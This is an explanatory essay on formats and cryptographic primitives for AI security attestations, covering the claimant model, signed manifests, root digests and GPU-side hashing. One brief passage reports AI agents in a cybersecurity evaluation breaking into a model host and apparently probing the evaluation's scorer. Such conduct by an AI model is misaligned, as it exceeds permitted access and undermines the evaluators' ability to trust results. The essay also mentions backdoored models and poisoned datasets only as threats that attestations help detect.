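# Standard Formats and Cryptographic Primitives for AI Security Attestations

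## What an AI security attestation is

An AI security attestation is a statement about an AI model or system, signed by an identified party so that others can check who made it and whether it has changed since. A developer might attest that a set of files is the model it released, or that it trained the model on a particular dataset. A testing laboratory might attest to a model's score, and an auditing firm to how the developer secures its systems. Customers, insurers and regulators depend on these statements because they mostly cannot check the facts themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more would not solve the problem on its own.

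Suppose a developer publishes a language model as four files. Two hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up most of the model. The third holds the configuration, and the fourth holds the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. An outside evaluator sends the model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and reports that it refused 970. An auditor reports on the developer's security controls, such as who can copy the weights and how staff log in. A bank must decide whether to run the model, based on the four files and signed statements from the developer, the evaluator and the auditor. These three are the *issuers*. The bank is the *relying party*, which acts on their statements.

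### What the buyer needs to know

The bank wants to know from the developer how the files it downloaded were made, and whether they are the ones the developer released, since someone in between could have swapped them. When the developer describes how it made the files, it is vouching for its own work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls a provider's checks on its own product first-party and a prospective user's checks second-party. Third-party checks come from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The evaluator and the auditor may not be third parties, because ISO/IEC counts even an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. So the bank should find out who hired the evaluator, and whether the developer could have stopped it from publishing a bad result.

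The bank also has to ask the evaluator which system it tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any claim that a system "has property P" into two assertions: that some configuration showed P under test, and that the system someone uses later is that configuration. They call a claim *bound* if a later party can reliably get from the name in the claim to the configuration behind it. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*, and although it may be true of some configuration, a later party can't reliably tell which one.

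For four downloaded files this is manageable, because the evaluator can identify the exact files. It gets much harder if the bank rents the model over the internet. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 values of a field called the system fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served a request. The most common fingerprint for each name never accounted for more than 18.8% of its responses. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot from May 2024 that users would assume was fixed, returned 37 different fingerprints. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field means, so a new value might reflect different hardware or serving software running the same weights, and the 37 fingerprints do not show that the model's behaviour changed 37 times. But a buyer cannot use the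 dated name or the fingerprint to confirm that it is using the configuration an evaluator tested.

Readers of the auditor's report also need to know what criteria the auditor used, how much the auditor relied on the developer's word, and how long ago the audit took place. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much an audit relies on the developer's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

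Anyone relying on an attestation also has to trust that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used schemes for vouching for a company's information security. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also claimed that Delve steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports. Delve denied the allegations and said, as TechInformed reported, that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, and that only independent licensed auditors issue the final ones. Whoever is right, IANS notes that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it. A digital signature on the disputed reports would not have helped those companies much, because it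 would have proved only who issued them.

### Three meanings of one word

Auditors, chip designers and software engineers mean different things by "attestation". *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, RFC 9943), an internet standard on logging signed statements, quotes two quite different definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and advises writers to qualify the word for their audience. NIST lists both definitions in one glossary entry.

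The auditors' meaning of attestation could be called *conformity attestation*. NIST takes this meaning from ISO/IEC, which defines attestation as issuing a statement "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The statement is based on a decision made after a review of the evidence. ISO/IEC adds that the assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. It calls the statement a declaration when the provider issues it about its own product and a certification when a third party issues it. For example, once the duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act apply, the provider of such a system will have to draw up a machine-readable, signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and keep it for ten years, according to the European Commission's *Article 47* page.

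Chip designers use "attestation" to mean *remote attestation*, in which hardware measures what a machine has loaded, signs the measurements, and sends them to a remote verifier, who checks the signature and the values. This process does not assess whether the software is any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies it to a public agency that uses a language model to help judge grant applications. Before the evaluation starts, the processor computes a chain of hashes over the program code, model weights, scoring rubric and prompt template. It signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier then compares the report with a reference list that the agency signed when it adopted the policy. If the agency had quietly edited the rubric, the hashes would not match.

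In software engineering, the term has another meaning. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of an industry framework for securing how software is built, defines a *software attestation* as an authenticated statement about one or more software artifacts, and distinguishes it from remote attestation. It also contrasts software attestations with the older practice of signing a file directly. A bare signature conveys a single bit of information, and signer and reader must agree beforehand on what that bit means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for release". Each additional meaning requires another set of keys. In a software attestation, the text states the meaning and the signature shows only who wrote it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives an example from AI and reports that since March 2025, NVIDIA has shipped a signature in a common format with every model it publishes in its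 NGC catalogue.

The three meanings can overlap in one document. For example, a declaration of conformity could be issued as a signed, machine-readable statement about a particular set of files. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a design in which secure hardware (Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips) produces evidence that a generative model has some claimed property. The remote attestation then supports the sort of claim an evaluator would otherwise make on its own authority. From here on, "attestation" alone has the broad meaning given at the start, and a hardware report is always called a "remote attestation".

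### Who claims what

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group in which Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Anthropic and others work on AI security. It recommends that model makers adopt the "claimant model", in which the producer of an AI model makes claims about it in signed attestations. The consumer first decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature. If it trusts the identity and the signature is valid, it can believe the contents. If a claim later proves false, the consumer trusts that identity less.

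CoSAI sorts claims by their form:

- An *integrity claim* has the form: model X has this digest. (A digest is a short string computed from a file, and in practice no two different files share one.)
- A *provenance claim* has the form: someone made model X by following process P with inputs I.
- A *property claim* has the form: model X has property P. A benchmark score is CoSAI's own example.

Every claim also includes the words "as attested by identity A". CoSAI notes that the integrity and provenance forms come from ordinary software practice, and that it added the third form because the behaviour of AI systems is hard to infer from how they were built.

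CoSAI's account leaves open who discovers that a claim is false, and the consumer who believed it usually can't. The original version, the *Claimant Model* in the documentation for Trillian, Google's software for running logs, adds two roles to the claimant and the *believer*, who takes an action he would not take if the claim were false. A *verifier* can test the claim, and an *arbiter* acts on false ones. The model also requires that the claimant sign the statement, that a reader be able to work out the claim from the statement without further context, and that the claim be falsifiable. "Refused 97%" fails the second condition because it doesn't specify the requests, files or settings. "Security is appropriate to the risk" arguably fails the third.

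A single statement can contain claims that different parties must verify. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of an imaginary company, PhoneCo, that signs a manifest containing a hash and a version number for each software update. By publishing a manifest, PhoneCo claims that the update has that hash, that no other update has the same version number, and that the update works and has no known weaknesses. Only PhoneCo can tell whether a hash belongs to a genuine release, but anybody can look for duplicate version numbers, and checking the last claim requires a security company to analyse the update. If a thief steals PhoneCo's signing key, the thief can put valid signatures on malicious updates, so PhoneCo's staff have to keep watching for manifests they do not recognise.

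The statements in the bank's possession sort as follows.

| Statement | Kind of claim | How the bank could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: these four files have these digests | Integrity | Compute the digests of its own copies and compare |
| Developer: we trained the model on this dataset by this procedure | Provenance | Hardly at all, without repeating the training or obtaining evidence from the machines that did it |
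| Evaluator: the model in these files refused 970 of 1,000 requests | Property | Run the test again, if the evaluator will share the requests |
| Auditor: the developer meets these security requirements | Property, but of a company | Pay for another audit |

The auditor's statement fits CoSAI's forms badly because they all begin with "model X", and the auditor has examined a company. ISO/IEC allows the object of an assessment to be a product, a process, a person or an organisation. But a company has no digest, and it keeps changing after the auditor leaves. The auditor can sign the report as a file, which gives the bank a sound integrity claim about the document. Somebody would have to make a separate claim that the controls described in it protected these particular weights during training.

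The evaluator and the auditor also reach different kinds of conclusions. In ISO/IEC's terms, the evaluator has done *testing*, which determines a characteristic according to a procedure, while an *audit* determines how far its object meets requirements set in advance. The evaluator measured 970 refusals, and the bank decides whether that is enough.

### From the files to the decision

Several layers connect the four files to the bank's decision. The *artifact* is what the evaluator's result is about, here the four files together. A *digest* identifies each file by its exact contents, so changing a single byte changes the digest. The *statement* ties those digests to a *predicate*, which records what the evaluator found. An *envelope* packs the statement and its signature into one object. The *signature* shows that whoever holds the evaluator's private key signed exactly this statement. A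 *log* keeps a lasting record that the statement exists, and its readers can detect whether the operator has rewritten that record. The relying party's *policy* is the set of rules by which the bank decides which issuers to believe, about what, and what else it requires.

The policy can also include rules about things the signed statements do not cover. CoSAI gives the example of an organisation that refuses all models in the pickle format, a way of storing Python data that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. The organisation would refuse such a model even if it had a valid signature from a trusted developer.

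None of the layers below the policy makes a claim true. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Birkholz and colleagues say that logs do not prevent issuers from being dishonest, but hold them accountable if they are. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes an evidence envelope for AI agents that work across several companies, and says that it "does not convert producer assertions into ground truth".

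### Formats, primitives and security standards

The difference between formats, cryptographic primitives and security standards matters to the bank, although people in this field often call them all "standards". A *format* defines how an issuer writes down a claim, including the fields, their names, and where the digest goes. A cryptographic *primitive*, such as a hash function or a signature scheme, is a basic building block that makes part of the claim checkable. A *security standard* sets requirements, for instance that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval.

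SLSA contains both a security standard and attestation formats, and keeps them separate. Its levels set out how well a producer should protect the software build process. Its formats, which SLSA recommends but does not require, give producers a way to report what they did. A producer could therefore meet a demanding level and report it in another format, or use SLSA's format correctly to describe a poorly protected build.

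To check the developer's integrity claim, the bank needs only a format and two primitives, a hash function and a signature scheme, because the only requirement is that the digests match. The auditor's report also needs a security standard. If the auditor and developer didn't agree on specific requirements beforehand, the bank may receive a well-formed, validly signed file saying that controls were "adequate" and have no way to tell what that rules out. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI auditing in general needs a meaningful set of safety and security standards to audit companies against, and strong incentives for the companies to comply.

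## Arguments for and against a common format

If the developer, the evaluator and the auditor each sent the bank a signed PDF, somebody at the bank could read all three and make a decision. The case for a common format depends on there being many banks, many auditors and many models. It has four premises:

1. Many issuers and many relying parties need to exchange evidence.
2. When issuers use private formats, somebody has to build a translator for each pair of issuer and reader.
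3. Software can check a statement automatically only if it knows which field holds what.
4. If different developers' evidence sits in the same fields, people can compare it, and can search it after an incident.

These premises hold to different degrees, and most objections to a common format are really objections to one of them.

### Who is asking for evidence

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes any material deviations from the Act and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the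 company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

One clause of the Act comes close to requiring a common format. Developers must provide summaries of their risk assessments "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". But the clause does not specify a format, and the Act does not define the term, so one developer could publish a spreadsheet and another a file in its own layout. The clause also applies only to the developer's summaries. The auditor can write its report in any form and need not include a version number or digest to show which model files the audit covered. The state Senate passed this wording in May, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.

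California's AB 1405 became law in September. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a state registry may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Their reports must set out the scope, results and limitations of the audit, and include a signed and dated statement that it followed the statute. The law does not specify a machine-readable format for these reports. The registry will give each auditor a unique number, which would help the bank confirm that its auditor is registered. However, auditors do not have to register a public key, the published half of a key pair with which anyone can check a signature. The bank therefore could not tell from the number alone whether a digital signature came from that auditor.

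The European Commission gained enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and how they train their models. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The reported descriptions give the subjects of the requests but not the form the answers should take.

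The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as a voluntary two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single testing method, and the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) specifies no data format either. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

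These laws and agreements show growing demand for evidence, but they support the first premise less than they might seem to. The Illinois audit duty covers only very large developers, so the two state offices that receive the reports will have only a few PDFs to read. The Commission has only 30-odd correspondents and could send them all its own template.

The market provides the better support for the first premise. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is a relying party when it downloads the model and an issuer when it passes the result on, so one release can lead to a long chain of statements. Evidence may also travel between governments. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must designate any federal requirements that it considers equivalent to its own, and a developer can then satisfy the state by meeting those. An audit report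 written for one authority could easily reach another authority and the bank.

### Counting the translators

Suppose 10 issuers each have a private format and 20 readers want evidence from all of them. Each reader needs a translator for each issuer, for a total of up to 200 (10 × 20). With a common format, each issuer needs one adapter to write it and each reader needs one to read it, for a total of 30 (10 + 20). An eleventh issuer adds up to 20 translators without a common format, but only one adapter with it. The advantage disappears with small numbers, since two issuers and two readers need four pieces of software either way.

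The figure of 30 assumes that every issuer and reader has switched. If only one of the ten issuers switches, and all 20 readers support the common format, the other nine issuers still need up to 180 translators. The issuer that switched and the 20 readers each need an adapter, which brings the total to 201, one more than before the switch. If a second issuer switches, the total falls to 182. The first issuer to adopt a common format therefore does work that mostly benefits later adopters, and it may take a regulator or a large customer to start adoption. CoSAI expects companies with basic signing to work alongside companies with detailed provenance records, and says they will often need software to translate between signature formats and metadata schemas.

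A bigger problem with the count is that translation only works if the issuers mean the same thing. A program can copy the number 970 into a field called "refusals", but it can't determine whether two evaluators agree on what a refusal is. They might disagree, for example, on whether to count an answer that declines the request and then gives a useful hint.

Issuers can agree on just the *envelope*, which here also covers where to put the issuer's name, the artifact's digest and the type of claim. They can also agree on the *content*, meaning what goes in the predicate. If the ten issuers agree only on the envelope, each of the 20 readers can use one program to check every signature and match every statement to its files. But the readers would still need up to 200 translators to interpret what the statements claim.

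Whoever writes a common format gets some say over what counts as evidence, and large companies are well placed to write it. Employees of Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters edited CoSAI's paper on model signing, and under the accord six companies will set standards for audits of themselves. A developer in that position might favour fields that its own tools already fill in, or leave out a field that would make it look bad.

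Without a common format, the platform with the most customers can still impose its own. CoSAI gives the example of Amazon's signing service, which works well with other Amazon products and ties its users to them. An open format lets a small evaluator define a new predicate, and CoSAI points out that parties other than the producer can add claims about a model as separate attestations. The evaluator can therefore publish its claims, but a bank's software may read only the predicate that the large vendors use. I would be more reassured by a standards group in which auditors, buyers and regulators vote on the content.

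### What software can check

The third premise holds best for questions about files. In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download. METR, a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That finding does not show whether they altered any hosted model.

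If the bank had downloaded its four files from a host in that position, it would first need the developer's signing identity from another source, such as the contract, because an intruder who controls the host could replace a key stored there. The bank would then check the developer's signature on the manifest, which lists the files and their digests. This check would fail if the manifest had been altered. Finally, the bank would compute the digests of its own copies and compare them with the manifest, which would reveal any change to the weights.

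Signing protects buyers from a model altered by a compromised distributor only if they refuse unsigned models, so CoSAI's claim that it "completely" eliminates this risk is too strong. The distributor could still offer even these buyers an old release with known faults and a genuine signature. CoSAI also warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. If that happens before the developer signs the model, it will still pass the bank's check.

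The bank could do all this with a private format. But a common format lets it use the same program for every developer that signs, so it can run the check every time it loads a model.

Test results and audits are harder for software to check. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when engineers may act on evidence about work done by AI agents. Koch points out that a result can fit its schema and still be irrelevant or out of date. Fixed fields let software confirm that evidence is present and complete, but not that it is sufficient for a particular decision.

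Koch's answer is to limit what each source can establish. Every source has a profile, which somebody other than the source maintains, listing the properties that its evidence may support. For a piece of evidence *e* that reports a pass:

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

The reader trusts only properties that are claimed in the evidence and allowed by the source's profile (Cap). A claim has enough support when the trusted properties together cover everything it requires and no supporting evidence reports a failure or an error.

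The bank might require three properties before it runs the model, each covered by a different profile. The developer's profile covers whether the files match the release, the evaluator's covers whether the model refuses at least 95% of a specified set of cyberattack requests, and the auditor's covers whether copying the weights requires a second person's approval. If the developer's statement also included a refusal rate, Koch's strict version would reject the statement for going beyond its profile. If a second evaluator reported a failure on the same test, the first evaluator's pass would not override that failure. The evidence must also match the exact files and still be current.

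This is a design with reference code, and Koch does not claim to have shown that it works better in production. It also moves much of the effort to the bank, which has to write the profiles and keep them up to date. But it shows that a common format need not lead to automatic approval.

Box-ticking by issuers is still a real danger. The same worry arose earlier over the form on which the US government had software suppliers vouch for their own practices. Illinois auditors must say whether the developer "substantially complied", which could easily become a yes-or-no field. They must also explain each material deviation, and California's auditors must list what they did not assess. Those passages may matter more to the bank than a yes, and a yes-or-no field can't hold them. A sensible format would put the scope, date and digests in fixed fields and attach the full report by its digest. The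 bank's software could then send any report with deviations to a person.

People may also mistake a valid signature for a safety mark. CoSAI's paper claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", despite warning about what signing cannot guarantee. It offers no legal basis for this claim, and a signature proving that a developer released a faulty model could equally help someone suing the developer. California anticipated a similar confusion about its registry, which must prominently state that registration is not a state endorsement. Software that checks attestations could likewise show who signed and what they claimed, instead of a green tick.

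### Comparing developers and searching after an incident

Suppose another evaluator reports that a rival developer's model refused 940 of 1,000 cyberattack requests. If both results are in a field called "refusal rate", the bank's software will rank the first model higher, 97% to 94%. The shared field makes this comparison easy, but the comparison is invalid if the second evaluator used harder requests or allowed more attempts. The software should compare the results only if both statements list the same requests, settings and scoring rule.

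Nobody has settled what those tests should be, so a common format might fix them too early. California's law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the accord's signatories have not yet written theirs. If a regulator made "refusal rate" the measure of cyber safety in 2027, developers would have a reason to improve that number even after researchers had found a better measure.

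The usual reply to the freezing objection is that formats can change. The format CoSAI recommends lets issuers add new predicates, and working groups have already drafted many for AI. An evaluator could publish version 2 of a test result while older software kept reading version 1. This works, but each new version makes results harder to compare with earlier ones, and each rival predicate makes them harder to compare across developers. The reply is therefore in tension with the fourth premise. Agreement on content makes most sense where people already measure the same thing in the same way, which at present is much more true of file digests than of safety tests.

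Searching after an incident needs less agreement than ranking does. Suppose a researcher finds harmful examples planted in a public dataset. If the bank's suppliers identify their training datasets by digest in a fixed field, the bank can quickly list the models trained on that dataset. With PDFs, somebody would have to read every report. The search will still miss any developer that left the field blank or used a slightly different copy of the dataset, so an empty result does not prove that the bank is safe. Koch describes a tool for making AI inventories that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. A search can then distinguish datasets a developer did not use from those whose use is unknown, but each of the rival inventory formats would need a way to record the difference.

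An attacker could run searches too. If a collection of audit statements had a field for "second person approves copying of weights", a thief could list the developers that lack this control. The 30 requests that the model in our example failed to refuse would help its developer fix the model, but also help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

However, a common format does not require anyone to publish every field. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as cybersecurity allows. Auditors see the unredacted versions, though the developer can restrict their note-taking and require them to work on its premises.

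Redaction complicates signing, because the auditor's digital signature on the full report will not verify on a copy whose text has changed. The auditor could sign both versions, or use *selective disclosure*, which lets readers check the signature while some fields stay hidden. Either way, the bank would know that the auditor signed the part it can see, and would have to decide whether that part is enough.

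### Agreeing on the envelope first

Two of the objections apply almost entirely to content. Issuers can agree on an envelope without deciding what a good cyber test is, so the agreement doesn't freeze a measure or create a list of controls to tick off. An envelope could become outdated if it allowed only one signature algorithm and somebody broke it, but its designers can allow other algorithms to replace it.

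The worry about attackers is also mostly about content. An envelope can hold only the digest of a confidential report, so outsiders learn just who signed it, when, and what it was about. Even this can reveal, for example, that a developer's yearly audit is late.

Large companies gain influence over the envelope if it accepts signatures only from identity services they run. CoSAI's recommended format reduces this risk by supporting traditional long-lived keys as well as short-lived certificates from newer services. Leaving the content open will not prevent people from confusing a valid signature with a safe model, because that confusion comes from the envelope itself. It may even get worse when the signature is the only part that the bank's software can interpret.

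A common envelope is therefore easier to defend now, though it would provide only some of the benefits described in the four premises. The bank could check every issuer's signature with one program and match each statement to its files, but it would still need people to compare safety tests. Illinois could start small. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, whose emergency management agency decides the statement's form and required contents. The agency could ask each developer to include the public key it uses to sign its statements, so that the bank could look up the key somewhere other than the model's host.

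## Hashing: identifying the exact artifact

Every statement the bank receives has to identify the files it is about. Issuers identify each file by its digest rather than its name, because anybody can give a different file the same name. They compute the digest with a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal.

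Possible files vastly outnumber possible digests, so some different files must share a digest. Hash functions are useful because in practice nobody can find two files that do.

### What an attacker would have to do

NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties expected of any hash function NIST approves. The amounts of computation below are for generic attacks, in which the attacker tries inputs without exploiting a flaw in the function.

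| Property | What an attacker cannot feasibly do | Attempts needed for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Find an input that produces a randomly chosen digest | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | Find another input with the same digest as a given file | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| Collision resistance | Find any two different inputs that share a digest | About 2¹²⁸ |

Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can use any two inputs whose digests match, rather than having to match one particular digest. Among *n* inputs there are about *n*²/2 pairs. With 2¹²⁸ inputs there are about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, each with a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so a match becomes a realistic possibility. Even a machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need about ten trillion years to hash that many inputs.

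NIST's estimate of the work needed to find a second preimage is somewhat lower for long files. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks, and each intermediate result gives the attacker another target to match. By NIST's formula, finding a second preimage for a single 140-gigabyte (GB) file would take about 2²²⁵ operations, which is still far from feasible.

Collision resistance matters most when the issuer is dishonest. An intruder at the model's host needs a second preimage, meaning a different file that matches the digest the developer has already published, but a dishonest developer can choose both files. If the hash function weren't collision resistant, the developer could prepare a harmless model and a backdoored one (which misbehaves when a secret trigger appears in its input), then vary meaningless bytes in each until their digests matched. It could then send the harmless model to the evaluator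 and the backdoored one to the bank, and the evaluator's 970 refusals would appear to apply to the bank's model too. SHA-256 makes finding such a match infeasible, so the bank can detect the switch by comparing its digests with the evaluator's.

The older function SHA-1 protects much better against second preimages than against collisions. NIST rates its collision resistance at less than 80 bits (2⁸⁰ attempts) and disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. By the same formula, finding a second preimage for a 140 GB file would take about 2¹²⁹ attempts. A bank that relied on SHA-1 would therefore have reasonable protection against an intruder at the host, but not against the developer.

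### From four files to one root digest

Suppose the developer's model has 70 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, so the weights total 140 GB. The developer hashes each of the four files and lists the digests in a manifest. The digests here are invented and shortened.

| File | Size | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | under 1 MB | 5c1e…a7 |
| tokenizer.json | a few MB | b09d…3f |
| weights-1.safetensors | 70 GB | e47a…10 |
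| weights-2.safetensors | 70 GB | 216f…c8 |

The developer then hashes the manifest itself, which gives one *root digest*, say 9d3b…41. A change to any of the files alters the manifest, and therefore the root. The evaluator can therefore identify the whole model with 64 characters. (A root built as a tree of hashes also allows short proofs that one item is included, which transparency logs rely on.)

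The developer could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker might combine new weights with an old configuration, and every signature would still be valid. A manifest also reveals missing files. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone signs a small IBM model, deletes its config.json and runs the check again. The check fails even though the remaining files are unchanged.

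CoSAI recommends a signed manifest covering the whole model for similar reasons. It adds that a host may offer the same model in several file formats, and one digest per file lets a buyer check only the files it uses. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that stores such a manifest and its signature in one file.

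### Why identical files can give different roots

The bank will get the developer's root only if it builds the manifest in exactly the same way, so the names, order and encoding must all be fixed.

File names matter because programs load files by name. Suppose the root covered only the four digests, in alphabetical order of file name. Somebody could rename config.json to config.old without changing any digest or the order, so the root would stay the same. But a program that loads config.json would no longer find the model's settings. Either the root or the signature therefore has to cover the names.

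The order matters because hashing A followed by B gives a different result from hashing B followed by A, and two computers may list the same folder in different orders. Sorting by name fixes this. The encoding matters because the same list can be written as different bytes. For example, Windows separates folders with a backslash and Linux with a forward slash, and the two systems end lines of text differently. *GLEP 74*, the manifest rules of the Linux distribution Gentoo, requires paths relative to the manifest's folder, forward slashes, UTF-8 text, and a line feed between lines. A *canonical encoding* is a set of rules that gives every list exactly one byte form.

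Even with these rules, two honest parties can get different roots from identical files. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains a library that can hash files whole or split them into *shards*, which are 1 GB by default. Maruseac's code for the sharded option computes the root as a hash of all the shard hashes. Suppose the developer and the bank each compute a root by hashing all their digests together, but the developer hashes whole files and the bank hashes shards. Their roots will differ because the developer's combines 4 digests and the bank's combines 142. Each 70 GB file has 70 shards, and each small file counts as one.

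Other settings have the same effect. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, users can choose among three hash functions and tell the library to ignore certain files. By default, it ignores files belonging to Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. If the developer leaves out README.md and the bank includes it, their manifests won't match. An attacker can also alter an ignored file without failing the check, which is dangerous if the file is a script that runs when the model loads.

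Sigstore tells users to keep the same settings for signing and checking, though its library can also detect the signer's settings automatically, according to the *model_signing* page. That helps when everyone uses the same library. A different signing tool, listed on Code Maven, hashes each file with BLAKE2b-512, joins the hashes and signs the resulting string, so its combined value can't be compared with a Sigstore root.

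A root digest therefore works as a shared name only if it comes with the method used to compute it. In November 2025, García Veytia (2025) proposed a library command that prints the same model root that the library uses when signing. One user replied that he would put the root in other attestations about the model, which is what the evaluator needs to do. The command now appears in securesign's *Model Transparency*, the guide to a separately maintained copy of the library, and follows the same rules for ignored files as signing does. The evaluator would still be wise to list the four file digests next to the root. If the roots differ, the bank can then tell whether a file changed or only the settings did.

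### Hashing 140 gigabytes

Hashing time is proportional to the model's size. If one processor core hashes 1 GB a second, the bank needs 140 seconds to hash its 140 GB model. SHA-256 combines each block with the result of the one before, so cores can't split the work of hashing a single file. But two cores can hash the two weight files at the same time, which takes 70 seconds.

Sharding lets several cores hash the weights in parallel. With 14 cores, each hashes ten of the 140 weight shards, and the job takes about 10 seconds if the disk can supply 14 GB a second. If the disk supplies only 5 GB a second, the bank will wait 28 seconds however many cores it has. Sharding also makes the manifest longer, but 142 digests of 32 bytes each take up less than 5 kilobytes. BLAKE3, another of the library's hash functions, can run in parallel without shards.

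A wait of 10 seconds, or even 140, matters little for a single check after downloading. But CoSAI recommends checking again immediately before the model is loaded into memory, which could mean many checks a day across many machines. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), a company preprint, describes a program that refuses to start a model if its size or SHA-256 digest is wrong. Fisa acknowledges that somebody could still replace the file between the check and the loading.

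*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) narrows this gap by hashing the model after it is loaded into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. This also suits systems that load data from disk to the GPU without passing it through the main processor (CPU). Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash one block each. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs and repeats this until one digest remains.

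Gan and Ghodsi tested this on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest, GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Sentry was up to 269 times faster with SHA3, a newer family of hash functions. The speedup was smaller with SHA-256, from 1.1 to 30 times on their main test card, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The CPU also hashed sequentially in these comparisons, so hashing shards in parallel on the CPU would reduce the speedup.

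The other overheads were small, provided that Sentry hashed each layer in place in memory. For GPT2-XL, this took 54 MB of extra GPU memory, whereas first copying all the layers into one continuous block took 8,623 MB, as much as the model itself. Signing the result added about 9 milliseconds. However, the bank's model has more than 40 times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Its tree of small blocks also gives a different digest from a plain SHA-256 of each file, so the bank could use Sentry only if the developer had also published Sentry digests.

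Training data presents a different problem, because training programs shuffle it and often mix items from several providers. An ordinary hash would change with every shuffle. Sentry uses a *lattice hash*, which hashes each item separately and adds up the results:

D = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₖ) (mod *q*)

A sum of hashes doesn't depend on their order, so Sentry can keep a running total for each provider as the shuffled data arrives, then compare it with the total that the provider signed. A provider that removes an item can subtract its hash from the total without processing the rest again. With batches of 32 items, checking took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images, compared with 41% on a CPU. For a set of texts, it took 5%, compared with 76% on a CPU.

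The sum may be weaker against a dishonest provider, though. A provider who can choose thousands of items can search their many combinations for two different datasets with the same total. Gan and Ghodsi measured time, memory and storage, but they didn't measure how hard it would be to find such a collision in their 64-byte totals.

### Hiding a guessable value

Issuers sometimes want to commit to a result before revealing it. For example, an evaluator that fears the developer will press it to improve a bad score could publish a digest of the score on the day of the test and reveal the score a month later. Anyone could then check that the score had not changed.

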